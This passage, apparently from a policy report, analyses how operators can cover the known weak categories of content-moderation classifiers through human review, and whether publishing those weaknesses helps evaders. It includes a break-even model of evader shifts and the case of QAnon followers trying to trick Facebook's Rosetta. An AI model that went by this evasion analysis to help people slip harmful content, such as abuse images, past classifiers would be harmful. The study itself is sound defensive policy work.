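How much review a known gap requires depends on whether the operator uses the category, the score or both. Suppose reviewers never make mistakes and software can recognise the hypothetical weak category perfectly.

Reviewers who check all 19,741 unflagged items in the category review about 490 items for each of the 40 missed violations. Alternatively, the operator could lower the threshold for that category alone, so that recall rises from 60% to 80% and the false positive rate from 1% to 5%. The classifier would then flag 20 more violations and 796 more permitted items, and reviewers would check these 816 items, or about 41 for each additional violation.

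The lower threshold requires less human review because it uses both the documented weakness and the score, but it misses the 20 violations that the classifier scores lowest. The table divides the work into steps, including an intermediate threshold and a lower threshold for the rest of the traffic.

| Step | Extra reviews | Violations found | Reviews per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak category: raise recall from 60% to 75%, false positive rate from 1% to 3% | 413 | 15 | 28 |
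| Weak category: raise recall to 80%, false positive rate to 5% | 403 | 5 | 81 |
| Weak category: review everything still unflagged | 18,925 | 20 | 946 |
| Rest of the traffic: raise recall from 90% to 95%, false positive rate from 1% to 3% | 19,627 | 45 | 436 |

An operator with capacity for about 20,000 extra reviews would find the most violations by lowering the threshold first in the weak category and then in the rest of the traffic. This would find 65, compared with 40 from checking the whole weak category, but it would leave recall at 80% in the weak category and 95% elsewhere. If the weak category consisted of images of one group of children, the operator might reasonably accept finding fewer violations in total in order to protect those children as well as it protects others.

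Checking the whole weak category takes an average of 490 reviews for each violation found, so it is worth doing only if missing a violation is at least 490 times as bad as doing one review. At 30 seconds a review, each violation takes about four hours to find, and the last 20 take nearly eight hours each. Many people would consider four hours a short time to spend stopping an abuse image but far too long to spend removing an insult.

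If reviewers already check all 10,860 flagged items, the 816 extra reviews add less than 8% to their work. Checking the whole category would almost triple it. Many operators could therefore use the lower threshold, but only if they know which category is weak.

### What the review tools do

Operators' tools are mostly designed for content that a detector has already flagged. OpenAI's child-safety guide recommends human review of "high-confidence or high-severity signals". This makes sense before a ban or a report to the authorities, when a mistake could seriously harm an innocent person. But it doesn't catch harmful content that the classifier confidently rates as safe, because that content produces no strong signal to review.

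OpenAI's moderation guide is more flexible. It tells developers to use category scores for routing and human-review queues, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that OpenAI will keep upgrading the model, so rules based on particular scores may need recalibrating. After an upgrade, a score range that used to contain most of the uncertain items may contain few of them, and the weak categories may change too.

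ROOST's *Coop 1.0* announcement describes review software that shows reviewers the context of flagged content and records their decisions. The operator can require reviewers to select the policy behind each action and can let users appeal. An operator could use such software to give a category the classifier handles poorly its own queue, then count the violations reviewers find there. The operator would still have to write the rule that sends unflagged items to that queue.

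ROOST reports that one organisation serving tens of millions of users estimated that the annual cost of its safety tools fell by 95% after it switched. That saving is on software, not reviewers' wages, which make up much of the cost of covering a gap with human review.

Thorn's labels for nudity, apparent maturity and sexual content help moderators decide which suspected CSAM to look at first. Moderators need this help because Thorn's software classified more than 3.8 million files as suspected novel CSAM in 2025. At 30 seconds each, checking them would take about 32,000 hours across all its customers. But the labels come with detection results, so they can move a severe case up the queue but don't add an image that the main classifier missed.

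### Whether reviewers see what the classifier missed

The calculations so far assumed perfect reviewers. Suppose instead that a reviewer recognises 90% of violations and wrongly removes 1% of permitted items. Because violations are so rare among unflagged items, checking every unflagged item in the weak category would find 36 of the 40 violations but also remove 197 permitted items, more than five for every violation found. With the lower threshold, the reviewer would find 18 of the 20 violations and remove only eight permitted items.

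A second reviewer could check the 233 items that the first wanted to remove, a small addition to the original 19,741 reviews. If the two reviewers' errors were independent, about two wrongful removals would remain, along with 32 correct ones. But people find some of the same items hard, so the second check would probably help less than this.

Reviewers also disagree about what breaks a rule. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two researchers independently judged posts from the social network Bluesky, and a third settled their differences. The first two's agreement was 0.813 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good for moderation, but the judges were co-authors applying an agreed list of harms. The researchers judged 2.7% of a random sample of posts unsafe and concluded that harmful content can go undetected on Bluesky despite its automated tools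 and human moderators. Of the posts Bluesky had moderated, they judged about 16% safe.

Reviewers' deference to the classifier could be a more serious problem for covering a known gap, because they may trust it most where it is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. Some of the policies restrict fully automated decisions, others call for human discretion, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight. Green concludes that most of the evidence is against all three approaches.

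People who work with automated systems tend to check less for themselves. They follow wrong advice and fail to act when the system hasn't raised an alert. The second error is the relevant one for reviewers of unflagged content. Training and instructions to verify the system's output haven't eliminated the problem. In London, police officers overseeing a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in the United States often override risk scores, but typically in ways that detain more people and worsen racial disparities.

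Green's second objection is that requiring human review makes a flawed algorithm look safe and shifts blame for its mistakes from the organisation's leaders to low-ranking staff. A provider could misuse documentation in this way by writing "use human review for video" on a model card, making the operator responsible for the gap without showing that reviewers would find what the classifier misses.

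Some of this may not apply to moderation. Much of Green's evidence comes from people who saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding, but an operator can hide the score from its reviewers and mix flagged and unflagged items in one queue, so that they don't know what the classifier decided. An operator can also have people write routing rules in advance, as Lai and colleagues did, instead of relying on them to notice each mistake. Green also cites a more favorable result, an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

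Green also argues that an agency should stop using an algorithm that is too flawed to trust and can't be improved. This advice makes sense for sentencing, where a judge can decide without a risk score. It would be a poor choice for the operator of the invented classifier, who would lose a tool that catches 870 violations to avoid relying on people to catch the other 130.

A different part of Green's proposal suits moderation much better. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to publish evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get approval. An operator could likewise test its own reviewers before relying on them to cover a gap. For hate speech, it could place known violations in the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. For CSAM, it would need help from a body such as NCMEC.

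### Delay and staffing

A violation does harm while it waits for a reviewer. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) used the time between a post and its moderation label to estimate how much of the work people do. Labels that appeared in large numbers within seconds were probably automatic, while those that seemed to involve people took hours or days. That delay gives users plenty of time to copy an image.

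An operator can hide items until someone has reviewed them. At the lower threshold, this would delay 796 permitted items in the hypothetical weak category. Hiding everything unflagged in that category would delay 19,701, which most users of a video service wouldn't tolerate for long.

Each item sent for review also makes the items behind it wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in its routing rule. Its total cost combines the costs of each item waiting in the queue, each review, and each mistake the model makes when it decides alone. The best policy sends an item to a person only if the expected cost of the model's mistake is greater than the combined cost of the review and the delay it causes. As the backlog grows, the model has to be less reliable on an item before human review is worthwhile, and once the queue is full, no more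 items can be added.

They tested the policy on mathematics and medical questions, not moderation, and assumed that the experts were always right. When the experts were too slow to clear the queue, a version of the policy that ignored the backlog did much worse.

Saketos and colleagues also describe a problem that applies directly to moderation. The system gets evidence of whether the model was right only when a person reviews the item. If early results make the model look reliable on some kind of item, the system stops sending those items to people, so nothing can correct that impression if it is wrong. They avoid this by assuming the worst about any confidence level until enough reviews have shown otherwise. An operator that never reviews low-scoring videos has the same problem, since its records contain no evidence of the violations it missed. A model card can solve this by listing the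 kinds of videos in which the classifier is known to miss violations, so that the operator can review them.

Staff cuts can quickly undo a plan to cover a gap with human review. Suppose a team can do 12,000 reviews in the period covered by the invented traffic, enough for the 10,860 flagged items and the 816 extra ones from the weak category. If the operator cuts the team by a tenth, its capacity falls to 10,800, which isn't enough even for the flagged items. The reviews for the weak category are likely to be dropped first, because nobody complains about undetected violations. The model card and the operator's written policy may still list that content as checked by people.

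### Exposure to harmful material

Kelley and colleagues, who held workshops with 43 online safety specialists, list the emotional toll on reviewers among the longstanding problems in child safety. OpenAI tells developers to invest in training, support and a well-being programme for people who review CSAM, and to use tools that limit unnecessary exposure. It also says that reviewers should understand the limits of any automated system, so some of a model card's contents should reach them as well as the engineers who choose thresholds.

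Covering the invented gap would add fairly little to this harm. Reviewers who check all flagged items already see 870 violations, and checking the whole weak category would add 40. It would affect users' privacy more, because reviewers would look at 19,701 permitted items. The lower threshold reduces that number to 796, which is another strong reason to combine the category with the score.

The specialists in Kelley and colleagues' workshops hoped that generative AI would improve moderators' well-being. An operator could have a model examine the worst images so that fewer people have to see them, but the model might miss some of the images that the classifier misses.

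## Whether published weaknesses help evaders more than operators

Nobody appears to have measured how operators and evaders respond when a provider publishes a moderation classifier's weaknesses, but arithmetic shows how strongly evaders would have to respond to cancel out operators' gains.

### A break-even point

The following illustrative model doesn't come from the literature. Let v1 and v2 be the number of violations inside and outside the weak category, and let r1 and r2 be the classifier's recall on each. After publication, operators raise recall in the weak category to r1′, and evaders who have read about the weakness move a share s of the outside violations into that category.

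Operators then catch v1(r1′ − r1) more of the violations that were already in the category. Each violation that moves used to face recall of r2 and now faces r1′, so the shift adds s·v2(r2 − r1′) misses. Publication therefore reduces misses when

v1(r1′ − r1) > s·v2(r2 − r1′)

The invented classifier catches 60% of the 100 violations in its weak category and 90% of the 900 elsewhere. If operators raise recall in the weak category to 80%, they catch 20 more violations there. But every ten violations that move into the weak category from elsewhere add one miss on average, because the classifier catches 80% of them instead of 90%. These extra misses cancel the gain when 200 of the 900 move, so the break-even value of s is about 22%.

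| Recall in the weak category after publication | Extra violations caught if nobody moves | Share of outside violations that must move to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (operators do nothing) | 0 | Any shift does harm |
| 70% | 10 | 5.6% |
| 80% | 20 | 22% |
| 85% | 25 | 56% |
| 87% | 27 | 100% |
| 90% (gap closed) | 30 | No shift does harm |

The break-even share rises much faster than the operators' improvement. A gain of 20 percentage points can offset a shift four times as large as a gain of 10 can. If recall in the weak category reached 87%, the classifier's overall recall before publication, even a complete move into that category would leave the number of misses unchanged.

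Operators are unlikely to respond equally. If operators with half of the traffic raise recall in the weak category to 80% and the rest do nothing, average recall there is 70%. The break-even share is then 5.6% if evaders spread evenly. If the evaders who move all choose platforms that did nothing, the break-even share falls to 3.7%, or about 33 violations.

Narrow weaknesses are also riskier to publish than equally severe broad ones, because operators gain little from fixing a small category, while evaders can move into it from any other. If the weak category held only 20 of the 1,000 violations, raising its recall from 60% to 80% would catch four more, but that gain would disappear if about 4% of the other violations moved into the category.

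Evaders may also move before operators respond. Suppose 10% of the outside violations move immediately. Until operators act, 27 more violations get through each month than before publication. Once operators raise recall to 80%, 11 fewer get through each month than before publication, so each month of delay takes about two and a half months to make up. Telling operators before the public would avoid most of that loss.

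The model holds the total number of violations fixed, but publication could encourage people whom the risk of detection had deterred, or better detection could lead some to give up. It also assumes that operators would not have learned of the weakness without publication. If many would have, less of the improvement is due to publication. Evaders who found the gap themselves are already part of v1, and publication helps operators catch them. The model counts every miss as equally harmful and leaves out the permitted content that operators wrongly flag when they try to close the gap.

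### Swire on attackers and defenders

Swire compares the same two effects without putting numbers on them. The model has four cases, depending on how much disclosure helps each side.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Publishing a category in which the classifier is weak could help both evaders and operators a lot, which puts it in the matrix's "information sharing" cell. The matrix can't settle whether to publish in such cases, because the answer depends on how much publishing helps each side.

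Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders more when they are numerous, when nobody can reach them without also reaching attackers, and when no one can order them to act. An army can identify its own members and tell them what to do, so it gains little by telling the public.

OpenAI approves each organisation that uses its CSAM classifier, so it can warn them all about its weaknesses privately. It can't do that for gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download without giving a name. A public document is the only way to warn every operator of such a model, so the case for publishing weaknesses is stronger for freely available classifiers than for restricted ones.

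An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), illustrates why secrecy helps less when attackers learn more from each attempt. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees it collapse will walk around it next time and can tell others where it is. A hidden camera can record many trespassers without any of them learning where it is.

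In moderation, an immediate block is like the pit, because the user sees it happen, while a later check by a reviewer is more like the camera. Swire adds that a defender can fill in old pits and dig new ones between attacks, which makes a map of the old ones useless. An operator can do something similar by sending reviewers a random selection of unflagged items from a weak category. An evader who has read the model card knows that the classifier is weak there but can't tell whether a reviewer will see a particular item. The operator can change the selection at any time, like the key in Kerckhoffs's principle.

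Shostack + Friends Blog adds that information about weaknesses flows through restricted and underground channels as well as public ones. If evaders already share a weakness among themselves, publishing it helps them little and gives operators information they lacked. The reverse is true if only the provider knows about the weakness.

### Strategic classification

In computer science, strategic classification is the study of how people adapt to automated decisions. The usual example is a bank whose loan applicants adjust whatever it measures, such as how many credit cards they hold. Researchers have asked whether the bank does better by hiding its classifier.

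Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as

price of opacity = error when people respond to their guess at the classifier − error when they respond to the real one

A bank can make fewer mistakes by revealing its loan classifier than by keeping it secret. This assumes the bank has already allowed for gaming by setting a higher bar, which creditworthy applicants can reach if they know what to adjust. When the classifier is secret, people estimate it from other applicants' results. Even a good estimate can leave many of them just short of the bar, because applicants who adjust tend to end up close to it.

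Secrecy must increase a classifier's error rate if it changes the outcome for a share of people more than twice the error rate under transparency. For example, if a transparent classifier is wrong about 5% of people, secrecy can correct at most those 5%. If secrecy changes the outcome for more than 10% of people, it must create more mistakes than it corrects.

Ghalme and colleagues compared a secret classifier with a public one on 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, simulating how applicants would adjust six features. When each applicant had seen only a few other results, the secret classifier was about 9 percentage points less accurate than the public one. When each had seen 4,096 results, it was still about 4 points less accurate. In an artificial population made by mixing two groups, however, the secret classifier was consistently more accurate.

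In this work's model, secrecy changes outcomes only from approval to denial. The equivalent in moderation is a post that would stay up under transparency but is blocked under secrecy. Secrecy can therefore cause more wrongful blocks, but it can't let through a violation that transparency would have stopped. So the work doesn't prove that secrecy backfires in moderation, and an operator worried only about missed violations could cite the model in favour of secrecy.

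The result is more relevant to people who post permitted content and want to avoid wrongful removal. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial services often flagged replies condemning hate speech. People who write such replies might benefit from knowing which ones a classifier tends to misjudge, much as creditworthy applicants benefit from knowing the bank's rule. This is a reason to publish weaknesses that cause false positives, though it applies less to CSAM, since few parents would study a classifier before sending a family photograph.

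*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers a decision-maker that keeps updating its classifier as people arrive one at a time. When the current version is secret, people respond to a weighted average of earlier versions. The latest has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. A γ near 1 means people are slow to forget old versions.

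In the worst case, keeping a classifier secret can multiply the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), or roughly ten when γ is 0.9, where γ sets how slowly old versions fade from the average that people adapt to. After the decision-maker corrects the classifier, people keep adapting to the old versions, and the mistakes continue until those versions fade. The multiplier could also be the largest number of different starting points that people can make look the same, because the decision-maker can't tell which one a person started from.

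These results also apply poorly to content moderation. Shao and colleagues assume that people know every past classifier exactly, and that some available classifier would make no mistakes once everyone had adapted to it. A classifier with a persistent weak category doesn't meet the second assumption. They also assume that the decision-maker learns the right answer after every decision, but an operator rarely learns about the violations it missed. In the example that produces the tenfold increase, the extra mistakes are again wrongful rejections.

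Both papers compare hiding a classifier with revealing all of it, which is closest to releasing a model's weights. Neither covers publishing error rates. They show that secrecy can have drawbacks even for an organisation that cares only about accuracy, but not that publishing which categories a classifier handles poorly would reduce the number of missed violations.

### Attacks after software disclosures

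Some of the best evidence on how attackers respond to published weaknesses comes from software. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used records from 14 honeypots, which are computers placed online to attract attacks, to count attempts to exploit 328 software flaws. Honeypots have no legitimate users, so attacks are easy to recognise. The records covered nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Some flaws were published or patched during that time, so the researchers could compare attacks before and after.

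On average, publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks a day, and patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. These estimates are uncertain. Nearly all of the 0.74 comes from three of the eight comparisons between periods, and none of the three is statistically significant. Attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws. In a regression that allowed for differences between flaws, the increase after publication was only 0.11 attacks a day, and patched flaws attracted more attacks than unpatched public ones.

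When Arora and colleagues also accounted for the time since publication and patching, they again found that patching a known flaw reduced attacks. Attacks surged after publication, then gradually declined. This pattern seems more believable than any of the individual figures.

Attackers also seemed to learn from patches. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch accompanied the announcement, compared with 40 days when none did. A classifier provider could give away information in the same way by writing in its release notes that a new version is much better on some kind of content. Readers can infer that the old version, which some operators will still be running, was worse on that content.

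The honeypots recorded attack attempts but not damage, and they had no users who might install a patch. They therefore provide evidence about how attackers respond to published weaknesses, but not about whether defenders do enough to offset the attackers' response.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) analysed 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. They compared flaws announced to everyone at once (full disclosure) with flaws that the discoverer had first reported privately to software or security companies. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner, spread faster and reached a larger share of the firms, but they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same.

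In *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* (2016), published by the LSE, Ransbotham and Mitra say attackers give up on a flaw when it stops working. The earlier end to attacks under full disclosure therefore suggests that it also led firms to protect themselves sooner. They don't conclude that limited disclosure is better, and they warn that weaker or less sophisticated groups may suffer more from disclosure decisions.

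The early surge in attacks seems likely to carry over to classifiers, at least where evaders read the documentation. The early end to attacks is less likely to carry over, because it depends on a countermeasure good enough to make attackers move on. If operators raise recall in the weak category from 60% to 80% while recall elsewhere is 90%, evaders still have a reason to exploit the weak category until the gap closes or nearly closes.

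Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when people were reporting many flaws at once. They suggest that attackers may concentrate on busy periods, when security staff are stretched. A provider whose first model card lists several serious weaknesses would create a busy period for its customers. The provider could reduce the strain by telling customers early and ranking the weaknesses by urgency.

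The two studies support giving operators a head start, but not keeping them uninformed. Mitra and Ransbotham compared two ways of disclosing flaws, so their results can't show what would have happened if nobody had told the defenders.

### Facebook's Rosetta

In September 2018, Facebook described Rosetta, a system that reads the words in images so that other software can check them. According to Kastrenakes, in *Facebook is making AI that can identify offensive memes*, it was particularly useful for the text on memes. Facebook used it on a billion public images and videos a day, partly to find hate speech and hoaxes that fact-checkers had already debunked.

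WIRED's *QAnon Is Trying to Trick Facebook's Meme-Reading AI* reports that "Q", the anonymous figure behind the QAnon conspiracy theory, linked to news articles about Rosetta. Followers then began making altered memes that they hoped the system would misread. WIRED thought this looked like good evidence for the platforms' argument against openness, since the followers apparently hadn't been trying to defeat the system before.

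The case shows that publicity can prompt people to try to evade detection. However, WIRED couldn't say whether any of the attempts worked or how seriously anyone had tested them. In the break-even model, s counts only violations that move to where detection is worse, so a meme that Rosetta reads correctly doesn't count toward it.

Facebook had also explained how Rosetta worked but not where it failed, so the followers were guessing. They would have guessed even if Facebook had kept its error rates secret, but they might have learned from detailed published rates which guesses were right. The case is therefore better evidence about the effects of describing a system's design than about the effects of documenting its weaknesses.

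Tarleton Gillespie, who wrote a book on content moderation, told WIRED that openness was still worth the risk because "attacks reveal the limits of the current system" and show its designers how to improve it. If a company shields a system from such challenges, its weaknesses may not be properly tested until it matters most that the system works.

This is a good answer when the designers can see the attacks. QAnon followers shared their altered memes on a public message board, where an intern at NBC News noticed them, so Facebook could have collected the memes and tested Rosetta on them. Designers learn nothing from attacks they don't notice. With CSAM, each successful attack also delivers an abuse image to somebody. Testing on a closed evaluation server can reveal the same weakness without that harm.

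Designers also need time to act on what they learn. Carl Vondrick, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told WIRED that retraining a model on new examples could take from a few minutes to a few weeks, but would probably start an arms race. In October 2020 Facebook said it had removed about 1,700 pages, 5,600 groups and 18,700 Instagram accounts tied to QAnon, yet First Draft's *How QAnon content endures on social media through visuals and code words* found that the movement's content persisted on the company's platforms as its tactics changed. People determined to stay on a platform adapt to enforcement whether or not anyone documents the classifier.

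### What evaders learn without documentation

Other outsiders besides Hartmann and colleagues have studied classifiers without the owners' help. WIRED reports that researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found weaknesses in the image filter of WeChat, a Chinese social network. Ghalme and colleagues note that a project in Germany asked the public to donate their data so that it could reverse-engineer a secret credit score.

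These were organised projects by people with technical skills. They show that outsiders can learn about a secret classifier, but not how many evaders do so or how quickly. No published study appears to have compared how fast evaders find a weakness with and without documentation.

On many platforms, people can see whether a post has stayed up, so they can learn even from failed attempts to evade moderation. With CSAM, the risk of a police report discourages such testing, though people who share it may still learn from each other's experience.

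Evaders and operators also need different information. An evader who gets one item through has learned something useful without knowing the classifier's recall. An operator that discovers one missed item needs a labelled sample to tell whether it was a rare accident or one of thousands. Where trial and error is easy, operators may therefore learn much more from published error rates than evaders do.

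### What each level of detail gives evaders

David Byrden replied to Swire's article in an email that Farber (2004) forwarded as *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*. He objected to treating disclosure as if it had to cover every detail, since people who favour disclosure don't want to disclose everything. The same is true of classifiers, and how much disclosure helps evaders relative to operators depends on the level of detail.

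| Level of detail | What operators gain | What evaders gain | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rates | A basis for comparing products and planning reviews | Almost nothing, since the figures don't identify a weak category | None |
| Error rates by group or content type | A reason to add safeguards in particular places | A broad idea of where detection is worse | Software studies, indirectly |
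| Named failure categories | A more precise target for safeguards | A more precise idea of what the classifier misses | Rosetta, which is inconclusive |
| Thresholds | Help in choosing a setting | Little, unless they can also see scores | None |
| Failing examples | Material for testing and retraining | Specimens of content that the classifier missed | Almost none |
| The model's weights | The ability to run their own tests | The ability to test privately and without limit | Models of strategic classification |

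Overall error rates are the easiest information to justify publishing. Evaders can't use them to work out how to change their content, so s should be close to zero. Operators can't use them to protect a weak category either, but they can use them to compare products and see, for example, that one misses twice as much as another.

Error rates by content type are harder to judge, because operators can recognise some categories and not others, and evaders can move into some more easily than others. Language is a fairly safe category to publish, since software can identify Hungarian comments and someone who wants to insult French readers gains nothing by writing in Hungarian. Implicit hate speech is riskier, because operators can't reliably identify it and writers can change their style more easily than the language their audience reads. However, Hartmann and colleagues have already published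 that weakness, so withholding it now would not make it secret again.

OpenAI's figures for images of Black children are a difficult case because few operators can act on them directly. If recall for these images stays near 61% until OpenAI improves the classifier, any shift by evaders toward such images before then would add misses in the model. There is no evidence of such a shift, and the accountability argument for publishing the figures applies either way.

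Named failure categories are usually narrower than the groups for which providers report error rates, and the narrower the category, the stronger the case for telling operators before the public. If operators can't act on a description at all, publishing it might help evaders and has no immediate safety benefit, except for putting pressure on the provider to improve the model.

A provider's recommended range of thresholds helps every operator. Keeping a particular platform's exact setting private does very little harm to other operators, because they have different traffic and should choose their own settings.

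Failing examples are most useful to the people who build and test classifiers. The software evidence shows almost nothing about how much they help attackers. Arora and colleagues found no significant effect from the availability of working attack code, but because of their method, that estimate depended on a single software flaw.

Releasing a model's weights makes secrecy about its error rates much less useful, because evaders with suitable test material can look for weak categories without making failed attempts that an operator might notice. If the provider publishes no error rates, skilled evaders can still measure them, while small operators often lack the staff to do so. Releasing weights without error rates is therefore probably the worst combination for safety, and Chae and colleagues' survey of open-weight models suggests that it is common.

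### Measuring a shift

An operator could use the violations its classifier still catches to check whether publication has moved evaders into the weak category. Before publication, the invented classifier catches 60 violations in the weak category and 810 elsewhere. If 10% of the violations elsewhere move into the weak category and recall within each category stays the same, it catches 114 there and 729 elsewhere. The weak category's share of confirmed violations rises from about 7% to 14%, and the operator could notice this without knowing anything about the violations the classifier missed.

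The operator would need to count only items that score above the old threshold and leave out those found by new safeguards or extra reviews. Otherwise, its improved detection would look like a shift by evaders toward the weak category. That category could also grow for unrelated reasons, such as a general move from photographs to video. Comparing the result with results from platforms whose classifiers don't have the same weakness would help separate these causes.

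OpenAI's card offers an early chance to try this. A few companies used the classifier before OpenAI published the card on 16 November 2026, so they may have records from before and after publication. They could check whether the share of confirmed CSAM that falls into each published weak category has changed, if someone authorised to examine the images can sort the confirmed cases into those categories.
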